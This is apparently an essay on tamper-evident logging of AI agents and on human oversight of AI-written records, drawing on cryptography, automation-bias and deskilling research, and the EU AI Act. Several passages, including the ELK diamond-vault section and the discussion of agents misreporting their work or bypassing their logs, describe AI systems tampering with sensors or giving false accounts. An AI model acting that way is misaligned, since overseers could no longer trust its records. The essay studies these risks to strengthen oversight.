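Suppose the furniture company's AI assistant logs the number of chairs in each delivery and computes a toy hash for each entry. Starting from a hash of 0, the assistant multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of chairs and keeps the last two digits. The second delivery has 20 chairs and the previous hash is 14, so the calculation is 7 × 14 + 20 = 118 and the new hash is 18. Later, somebody who wants to hide five missing chairs changes the second entry from 20 to 25.

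| Delivery | Chairs in the original log | Original hash | Hash if delivery 2 becomes 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 31 | 57 | 92 |
| 4 | 8 | 07 | 52 |

Changing delivery 2 changes its hash and every hash after it. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 07, can run the calculation again, get 52 and know that the log has changed. They don't need to keep a copy of the log, so the method takes little storage.

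A forger can easily beat the toy version by also changing the fourth delivery to 63 chairs, which returns the final hash to 07. With SHA-256, there is no known way to work out which false entry would restore the old hash.

The idea of sealing records is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system that does this for AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on proving when a document existed. Schneier and Kelsey later developed a way to protect the older entries in a log after an attacker has taken over the computer that holds it.

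### When the same party holds the log and the last hash

A hash chain gives little protection against the person who runs it. Suppose the forger manages the company's computer system, which also holds the only copy of the final hash. The forger changes 20 to 25, recalculates the three later hashes and replaces the saved final hash, 07, with 52. Every check now passes because the false log matches its hashes.

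Deleting the most recent entries is even easier. If the manager removes the fourth delivery, the first three still form a valid chain that ends in 57. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges both weaknesses in the log of its biosecurity screening tool for AI systems. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key. An administrator with the key and edit access could still tamper with the log.

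The remedy is to give the last hash and the number of entries to someone the custodian doesn't control. The furniture company could email them to its supplier every evening. If the company later produced a different log, its final hash wouldn't match the supplier's copy. If the company showed two people different versions of the log, they could also discover this by comparing hashes.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log for AI agents that publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, the full system caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. Publishing one hash per 100 entries cost $2.30 for 100,000 entries.

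Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between parties who never agreed on anyone to trust. They say that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for checks inside one organisation, and that two parties who already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may find it cheaper and simpler to use that.

However often the custodian sends out a hash, someone can alter entries made since the last one, and the next hash won't reveal the change. If the supplier gets the hash at six in the evening, someone can still rewrite the afternoon's entries at five. An attacker who has taken over the computer can also add false entries, which the system will then protect from alteration just as it does true ones.

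### Merkle trees and signed pictures

Checking a hash chain from the start means going through every entry, which is slow for a large log and requires the custodian to share all of it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four deliveries, the computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of deliveries 1 and 2 and those of 3 and 4. It combines those two results into a single hash called the *root*.

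To prove that delivery 2 is in the log, the company shows the supplier that entry, the hash of delivery 1 and the combined hash of deliveries 3 and 4. The supplier can then calculate the root and compare it with the copy they already have, without seeing the other deliveries.

The proof grows much more slowly than the log. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a log of a million entries has about 20 levels, and roughly 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to it. With SHA-256, those hashes take up about 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needed three kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose fake website certificates, already uses the same kind of tree.

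A short proof that an entry is in the log is useful to someone who already has the entry, but if the AI assistant never logged a delivery, there is no entry to check.

A hash doesn't identify who made a record, so many systems add a *digital signature*. The maker of a file signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, publishes the best-known standard for signing pictures, video and audio. When a camera that follows the standard takes a picture, it attaches a signed statement of which device took it and when. Editing software that follows the standard adds a signed statement of what it changed. If somebody then alters the picture with software that doesn't follow the standard, the signature no longer matches.

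This would have helped in some of the doctored-video experiments, since the researchers edited the footage after recording it. It would help less with the phone filter that deletes a bystander as the picture is taken. If the phone signs the picture after the filter has run, the signature covers the altered picture, and a viewer would learn of the change only if the phone also recorded that the filter had been used.

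People can also remove a C2PA statement, for example by taking a screenshot. Since most genuine pictures don't have one, its absence proves very little. If someone photographs a fake picture on a good screen, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph.

### What an unchanged record can still get wrong

These methods can show that a record hasn't changed since a certain moment, but not that it was true or complete at that moment. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of another programming harness, aider, and then making aider write false entries while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

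Careful reading was much less reliable than comparing logs with a second copy of the messages between the model and the harness. In one test, the researchers altered one place in each of 115 logs. Twenty people read these along with untouched logs, three readers to each log, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones. In another test, whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs.

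A second record can show that something is missing without explaining why. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log for March is signed, its hash chain is intact, and it lists three emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. According to Zhao, nobody can tell until another record shows who sent it.

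In the same example, the agent logged that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the server that issues the firm's approvals has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would be much harder, because somebody would have to match every email at the gateway to an approval. Even then, the records wouldn't show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood what they were approving.

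A program can also write a false summary of a true and complete log. Even if the notetaker's audio of the delivery call has a valid signature and the supplier holds its hash, the summary can leave out the deposit. The company could sign the summary too, but that would show only which program wrote it and that nobody has edited it since. A "verified" badge next to the summary might even make people less likely to go back to the audio.

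### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that could interfere with a record before a camera captured it. In the thought experiment, the AI runs a high-security vault that holds a diamond, because the vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate.

One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. People look at some of these predictions and say which ones they like. Another part then searches huge numbers of possible actions for those that lead to a picture people would approve of, normally one of a diamond on its pedestal.

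Keeping the diamond safe would produce that picture, but so would replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The search could easily select the fake or the tampering, because the picture looks equally good. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive the owner.

Hash chains and signatures wouldn't expose a fake diamond, because the camera really did take those pictures and nobody changed them afterwards. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have several independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, since a clever enough plan might fool all of the sensors. They also think it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to be guarding it.

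It would be better to ask the AI whether a thief will tamper with the camera. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the tampering, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen. The problem is how to train it to report this. The owner could train it to answer questions about simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that people can't follow.

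The AI could do equally well in that training by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond, or by predicting what a person would conclude from watching the video and saying that. Christiano and colleagues call the second approach a *human simulator*. The two approaches give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people who supply the training answers are sometimes fooled too, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

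The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach from the same group. This approach examines why the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond, rather than relying on the AI's answer. The usual reason is that the diamond is still there. A different reason could be a sign of tampering, even when the picture looks normal.

The vault example is not evidence that any AI system has behaved this way. Christiano and colleagues also assume a much simpler kind of reasoning than real AI systems use. They defend the assumption by arguing that a training method meant to work in the worst case shouldn't fail in a simple one.

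A more practical objection is that the owner could open the vault and have a jeweller test the stone. That would probably work for a diamond, unless the AI had planned for the inspection. But it takes time and money, and an owner who has watched the same reassuring picture for years may see no reason to do it.

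## Does habitual deference weaken human oversight of AI?

The owner of the vault can send for a jeweller, and the furniture buyer can ask for the audio, but neither will bother without some reason to doubt the record. One of the most common reasons is that somebody remembers things differently. A habit of deferring to records could therefore harm oversight even if each act of deference is sensible. The argument has four steps:

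1. People who oversee AI systems learn most of what happened from records.
2. AI systems increasingly hold or write those records.
3. Overseers who habitually defer to records stop forming their own account of events, or stop trusting the one they have.
4. So a false record meets no independent check.

Overseers depend on records, since a manager with 40 AI agents can't watch them all work. AI now writes many records, including police reports and meeting notes. Its role may grow further in software development, where *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which AI agents describe each change to a program, link it to the problem it should solve and choose a human reviewer. The paper warns that a programmer might approve a wrong link without checking it. Later agents would then summarise the change incorrectly and send it to someone with the wrong expertise. This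 is a prediction about a proposed design, and nobody has measured how often it would happen.

The claim that habitual deference weakens oversight has mixed support. People remember less of what they expect to have on file, at least when the material is a list of words, which is fair evidence that relying on a record can stop them forming their own account. There is less evidence that they stop trusting memories they still have. Some students deleted true details after watching their camera footage, but they were reacting to a single video, so this doesn't show the effect of a long habit. None of these experiments followed overseers for long enough to see whether a habit of deference made them miss a false record they would once have caught, so the claim that it weakens oversight is an inference.

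The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else would catch the false record. If the company keeps the audio and somebody regularly listens to a sample of it, a reviewer's deference matters much less.

### Twenty false records in a thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the furniture company has 1,000 AI-written records of calls and deliveries, and 20 of them are false in some way that matters. The people involved in the events review the records. Reviewers who remember the events and are willing to use their memories catch 12 of the false records (60%) and miss 8. Reviewers who are used to deferring to the records catch only 2 (10%) and miss 18.

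But memory also produces false alarms. Suppose the reviewers who rely on their memories wrongly dispute 5% of the 980 true records, which is 49. Then 49 of their 61 disputes are mistaken, and a manager who always sides with the record will be right about 80% of the time.

The disputes are still useful. A record has a 2% chance of being false before anyone objects to it, and a 12 in 61 chance, or about 20%, after someone does. That is too low to justify rewriting the record but high enough to justify listening to the audio. Checking recordings at random would turn up about one false record in every 50, while checking only disputed ones would turn up about one in five.

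The company could handle disagreements in several ways, with very different results:

| Policy | Wrong records left |
|---|---|
| Reviewers mostly defer to the record | 18 |
| Reviewers use their memories, and their version always replaces the record | 57 |
| Reviewers use their memories, and someone checks each dispute against the audio | 8 |

The 57 errors are the 8 false records that nobody noticed and the 49 true ones that reviewers wrongly replaced. Trusting memory over the record would therefore be much worse than deferring to the record. The best policy is to treat a conflicting memory as a reason to check the record, which works only if reviewers still have conflicting memories and mention them.

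Whether a dispute is likely to be right also depends on how common false records are. With these reviewers, a dispute is more likely to be right than wrong once more than about 8% of records are false. A manager who assumes that 2% are false, when the real figure is 10%, will keep rejecting disputes that are more often right than wrong, much as the Post Office did with its sub-postmasters. Deference makes this mistake harder to correct, because managers learn how often a notetaker is wrong partly from the errors that reviewers report. If reviewers catch 2 false records instead of 12, the notetaker will seem to make a sixth as many errors, even though it hasn't improved.

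### When someone chooses which records to falsify

Someone who falsifies records can choose those of events that people are least likely to remember, whereas accidental errors can occur in any record. Suppose the 60% is an average, and reviewers catch 90% of false records about memorable events but only 30% of those about routine ones. If accidental errors are split equally between the two kinds, 8 of the 20 will get through, as before. If someone falsified only routine records, 14 would get through. Those 14 errors would probably all benefit the same person, whereas accidental errors would sometimes favour the company and sometimes the supplier.

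Discovering a single false record can expose a whole tampering scheme. Suppose a warehouse manager must falsify five records to hide a theft, and reviewers have an independent chance of catching each one. If they catch 60% of false records, all five will get through only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If deference lowers the catch rate to 10%, all five will get through 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Deference roughly doubles the number of accidental errors that survive, from 8 to 18, but it makes this theft nearly 60 times as likely to go unnoticed. Even if the manager falsified only routine records, reviewers with their own memories would miss all five just 17% of the time.

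An AI system could also misreport its own work without any plan to deceive, if its training rewarded reports that people accepted. Such training would favour errors that people miss over errors they catch, just as the search in the vault example could settle on a fake diamond. If the people who judge the reports mostly defer to them, the training will do little to discourage errors of any kind.

### Do people follow machines too readily?

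*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to accept wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses this distinction in a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software. The buyer who accepted a summary that left out the deposit made an error of omission.

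Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing a flying task with an automated aid followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves. They also cross-checked less when they had the aid.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The effect of effort suggests that errors in machine records may go uncorrected, because accepting a summary takes one click, while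 disputing it can mean searching through an hour of audio and arguing with a manager.

But other studies suggest that automation bias is often modest. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper about AI-written medical notes, cites research in which clinicians abandoned a correct prescribing decision in about 5% of cases after seeing wrong automated advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed an AI's incorrect advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If reviewers treated records the same way, the company would have more trouble with reviewers disputing correct records than with reviewers accepting wrong ones.

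These results may not carry over to records. The West Point study tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't measure how often people miss something an AI leaves out. *Beyond Time Saved* also notes that reviewing an AI's account of an appointment is quite different from accepting or rejecting one recommendation. The account may omit things or silently rearrange them, and it shapes how the clinician thinks about the case afterwards. According to the paper, the same mental habits probably apply, but the evidence is "not directly transferable".

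*Beyond Time Saved* also cites a study in which doctors who used ChatGPT diagnosed no more accurately than doctors without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than both groups. The paper sees this as a sign of superficial engagement with the AI's answers. The result may equally show too little deference, since the doctors using ChatGPT would have scored higher if they had copied its answers.

The most relevant evidence on records is still the exercise in which experienced police officers missed many of the errors in prewritten reports. But the exercise had no comparison group that believed a colleague had written the reports, so it doesn't show that the officers missed the errors because a machine was involved, and they may just have been poor proofreaders.

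### What happened to doctors who used AI

An overseer who checks less often might eventually become worse at checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5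 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed during it. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

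The results with AI also raise doubts about the explanation. On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they ever used it. If the only change had been that they had come to rely on the AI, their detection rate should not have fallen on days when they had it. However, the difference was small enough to be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

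*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that secondary measures, including the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is scarce too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this Polish study.

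A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

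| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI and showed no significant change from their starting level once it was removed. But they had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. The experienced group's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. And since the AI hadn't helped these doctors, they may never have relied on it.

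Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Skills might therefore dip while people depend on a tool and recover afterwards. The Norwegian trial is a better test of lasting damage, since it compared each doctor with themselves and covered more examinations. But overseers are more like the Polish doctors, because the AI that keeps their records is nearly always on and they need to notice when it fails.

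### Effort, practice and memory

People can also do worse without AI because they have practised less or don't try as hard. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second experiment, half of the participants could ask a chatbot for help with 11 fraction problems, then lost access without warning. They got 71% of the next three problems right, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. The gap was larger in the first experiment (57% against 74%), but the researchers' rule for excluding participants may have exaggerated it.

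The people without the chatbot had had more practice; the others wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. They may also have been less willing to make an effort once the chatbot was gone. In the first experiment, they skipped more of the final problems. In the second, those who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

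*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had requested AI help did worse after losing it, and their scores with the AI overstated how well they would do alone. A company that tests its reviewers only with their AI tools switched on will therefore probably overestimate how useful they would be as an independent check.

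The colonoscopy studies are weak evidence that relying on records damages memory, because none of them measured memory for events. Spotting a small polyp takes years of training, whereas remembering that a supplier mentioned a deposit mostly requires paying attention when he says it. The experiments with word lists also suggested that people who rely on a file can still memorise when they have to.

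They are more relevant to a different ability, judging whether a record is plausible without having seen the event. An experienced programmer might notice if an AI agent's log showed a long series of tests finishing in two seconds, while someone who hasn't run those tests for years might miss it. Most people who oversee AI agents weren't watching when the agents acted, so losing this judgement could weaken oversight more than losing memories would.

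### When only one side has the archive

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, offer an explanation of why deference might grow. They argue that one party to a relationship gains power over the other if it is much better at recording, finding and combining their shared history. They focus mainly on companies and their customers. In one example, a customer disputes a refused loan and the company cites old conversations with its AI as evidence, but the customer has no comparable record.

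One source of this power is what Dorri and Zwick call *narrative control*. Whoever holds a searchable archive can choose which episodes to bring up, present its logs as objective, and dismiss the other side's memory as faulty. Another source is dependence. Someone who often asks an AI "what did we decide last time?" may come to feel they can't manage without it, and switching to another company's product would mean losing the archive.

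This fits the case of the buyer, who might object to two or three summaries, lose each argument because the manager goes by the text, and then stop objecting. But Dorri and Zwick haven't tested their theoretical prediction that unequal memory makes people less confident in their own memories, especially people who weren't confident to begin with. In the lifelogging and chatbot experiments, people were, if anything, too sure of themselves.

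The theory also needs adjusting before it applies to oversight, because a customer is usually the weaker party, whereas a company that runs AI agents is supposed to be in charge of them. A company that owns every log may still be the weaker party if its managers can find things out only by asking the AI.

Dorri and Zwick propose remedies that would affect oversight in opposite ways. Giving both sides access to the same records would help, because the buyer could check the audio for any mention of the deposit. They also recommend that AI systems forget by design, for example by deleting records after a set time. That would protect customers from having their past used against them, but it would also destroy evidence of what the system did.

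### Was memory ever much of a check?

One could object that oversight has always relied on records because memory is poor. Auditors ask for receipts, and Mr Justice Leggatt preferred letters and emails to what witnesses recalled years later. On this view, AI-written records are only the latest improvement, and it is nostalgic to worry about deferring to them.

The objection is right about most individual disputes, as the invented example shows. But a receipt usually comes from someone other than the person claiming the expense, whereas an AI agent that logs its own work is like an employee who writes their own receipts. If a company uses one AI system to do the work, log it and summarise the log, a single fault can affect all three.

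A more serious problem for the argument is that nobody can remember what thousands of AI agents did last week, because nobody saw it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between people *in the loop*, who approve each decision, people *on the loop*, who step in when something goes wrong, and people *over the loop*, who only set goals and review overall results. People over the loop have almost no memories that a record could override, so they can't lose much by habitually deferring to records.

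That does limit the argument to events that people experienced. But AI agents email customers, change orders and act on instructions, and the people involved may remember some of this. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and 2% of the records are false, but staff have first-hand knowledge of only 100 actions. If staff catch 60% of the false records among those 100, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one and alerting the company. If they catch only 10%, the chance is about 18%. A little memory can therefore be valuable even at a very large scale, provided that the false records aren't all about actions that nobody witnessed.

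The best objection is that a second machine can provide the independent check by keeping its own record, which doesn't fade as human memory does. Comparing AI agents' logs with a separate copy of their messages exposed tampering far more reliably than human readers did. In the furniture company's case, a second system that caught 90% of the 20 false records would miss 2, while people relying on memory would miss 8. Losing employees' recollections matters much less when a company has a good second record.

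But the second machine needs its own source of information. If it reads only the first machine's summary, it will have no information about the deposit. Similarly, two recordings of the same call would miss a promise that the supplier made over lunch. The second machine may also defer to the first. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether AI systems that search for security flaws rely too heavily on another program's assurances, and its subtitle refers to their "asymmetric deference" to that program's evidence.

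Outside auditors have similar limits. They usually arrive months later and work from whatever the company kept. They can interview the staff, but if the staff's view of events came from the AI's summaries, the interviews will add little. An auditor would learn much more from another company's records of the same events.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on records and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A notetaker used for ordinary sales calls would probably not qualify.

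artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs for those systems must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

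Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, and it barely covers recording what the human overseers did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are inadequate because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what or how people carried out their oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

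Awareness is a weak safeguard. In the experiments with altered word lists, many people accepted a second false entry even after being warned specifically about the first. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise where the law puts the responsibility. It requires the company that provides the system to make awareness possible, but automation bias also depends on conditions at the organisation that uses the system, such as how work is arranged there. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people, but the duty concerning automation bias isn't addressed to it.

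Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer had deferred too readily, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

The Act comes closer to requiring an independent check in its rule on remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They may well make the same mistake if both look at the same two photographs after seeing the system's answer, but the rule is still much stronger than a duty to be aware. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

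None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as deciding asylum claims. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or part of one. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

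The same regulation strengthens outside checks on the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. The office will be able to appoint independent auditors, demand access to an AI system and order a company to keep its documents. But the regulation weakens the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

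A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

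## How can people keep an account that is independent of the record?

Besides making staff aware of automation bias, an organisation that wants an independent check on its AI systems can ask people for their own account before they see the machine's, and test whether they still notice errors. The evidence is much stronger for some of these practices than for others.

### Writing it down early

After a serious crime with many witnesses, the police may take days or weeks to interview everyone. *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009) introduced the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses fill in on their own. They picture themselves back at the scene and write down everything they remember, without guessing. Then they describe the people involved, sketch the scene and answer questions about things they may not have thought to mention, such as the lighting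 or who else was watching.

Gabbert and colleagues showed 42 adults a short film of an attempted car break-in. Half of them then filled in the booklet, which took about 30 minutes. A week later, everyone wrote down what they could remember. The people who had used the booklet gave an average of 62 correct details, compared with 46 for the others. They were also more accurate, with 93% of their details correct, compared with 88% for the others.

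*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) pooled 19 comparisons of this kind. People who had completed the booklet later gave accounts that were more detailed, by about half a standard deviation, and slightly more accurate, though the results varied a lot between studies. In their first accounts, people using the booklet reported about 23 more correct details and three more wrong ones than people who simply wrote down what they remembered. Two of the five researchers helped to develop the booklet and share its copyright, but they don't charge the police or researchers for it.

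An early account helps people remember, but it is much less clear that it helps them resist a false record they read later. In two experiments reported by Gabbert, Hope and colleagues in *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, people who had filled in the interview booklet repeated fewer false details. But Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, found no protection. They showed 141 students a film of a burglary. Some students then filled in the booklet, some wrote a free account and some did neither. One to two weeks later, the students read a news article containing eight false details and took a multiple-choice test. Those who had used the booklet chose the false details 30% of the time, compared with 28% for both other groups.

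Giving an early account can even make people more susceptible to errors in a later record. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, showed students an episode of a television thriller and then a written synopsis that got some details wrong. On a final test, students who had answered questions about the episode before reading the synopsis gave the false details 34% of the time, compared with 23% for those who hadn't. The early questions probably made students pay more attention to the same details in the synopsis, such as how the terrorist knocked out the flight attendant. When the final test came two days after the synopsis, the early questions reduced susceptibility instead.

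The effect of recalling events early also depends on how the later false account is written. In three experiments with a film of a bank robbery, *Telling a good story* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2019) found that early questions made people more suggestible only when the false details came with plenty of context in a coherent order. Putting the contextual sentences in random order removed the effect. A fluent AI summary of a meeting is much closer to the coherent version, so it may be the kind of record that an early account protects against least. However, the experiments did not use AI summaries, and their early questions covered the same details that the later account got wrong.

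These results are less discouraging for oversight than for psychology, because the early account still exists on paper. Suppose the furniture buyer writes "14th only if deposit arrives by Monday, certain" before opening the summary. Even if the summary later changes what the buyer remembers, the note stays the same, and the manager can compare it with the summary. The note may be wrong, but its errors don't come from the summary. The same reasoning supports the two-step police account.

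Half an hour is too long to spend writing up a routine sales call. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who spoke their answers finished sooner than people who typed them and were about as accurate. A one-minute voice memo might be enough for the buyer, as long as the notetaker used on the call doesn't transcribe it.

A chatbot can also take the first account. In Dando and Adam's 2025 study, *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, 90 adults watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered brief questions from a chatbot and another third answered similar questions from a person. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those questioned by a person and 38 for those who had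 given no early account. According to the paper's text, early accounts also reduced the number of invented details, but its table shows the fewest in the group that gave no early account.

ChatCharlie was a prototype that asked scripted questions, and the experiment didn't test misinformation. A chatbot that improvises could do harm while people are giving their account, as the one that praised people's false answers did. Dando and Adam also asked people to rate their confidence in their whole account, and the ratings didn't predict its accuracy. Marking each item as certain or unsure therefore seems better than giving the whole note one rating.

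### Deciding before the machine does

People can also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in an early online experiment with 199 people, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

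Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to get it. The figures below measure how well participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Condition | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
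|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% | 57% |

Thinking first reduced the damage from wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse than if they had never seen them. Overall accuracy did not change. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who had to think first were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. If that small loss is real, making people think first will lower accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong. It makes most sense where a missed error would be very harmful, or where someone can settle disagreements by checking the original.

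Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found these designs more complex and tended to dislike the ones that protected them best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, which is a problem for a company that wants to protect its least careful reviewers.

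*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a larger gain, but from an experiment in which ChatGPT's answers were always correct. The 130 participants tried two puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those who answered first and could then consult it got 67%, up from 38% on their first attempt, and used about twice as many prompts as the group that had ChatGPT from the start. The experiment shows that trying a problem first can make people more willing to use good advice, but it didn't test whether doing so helps them reject bad advice.

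*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 398 people with a writing task. One group could use the AI's writing help only after working on the task themselves. When they later looked for errors in other passages, they had the highest accuracy for the time they spent, though they did not necessarily catch the most errors.

In all these experiments, people could study the picture, puzzle or passage for themselves. The buyer can't do that with a call that is over, so their first answer has to come from memory. A supervisor judging an AI agent's work is in a better position because they can look at some of the raw output before reading the AI's assessment.

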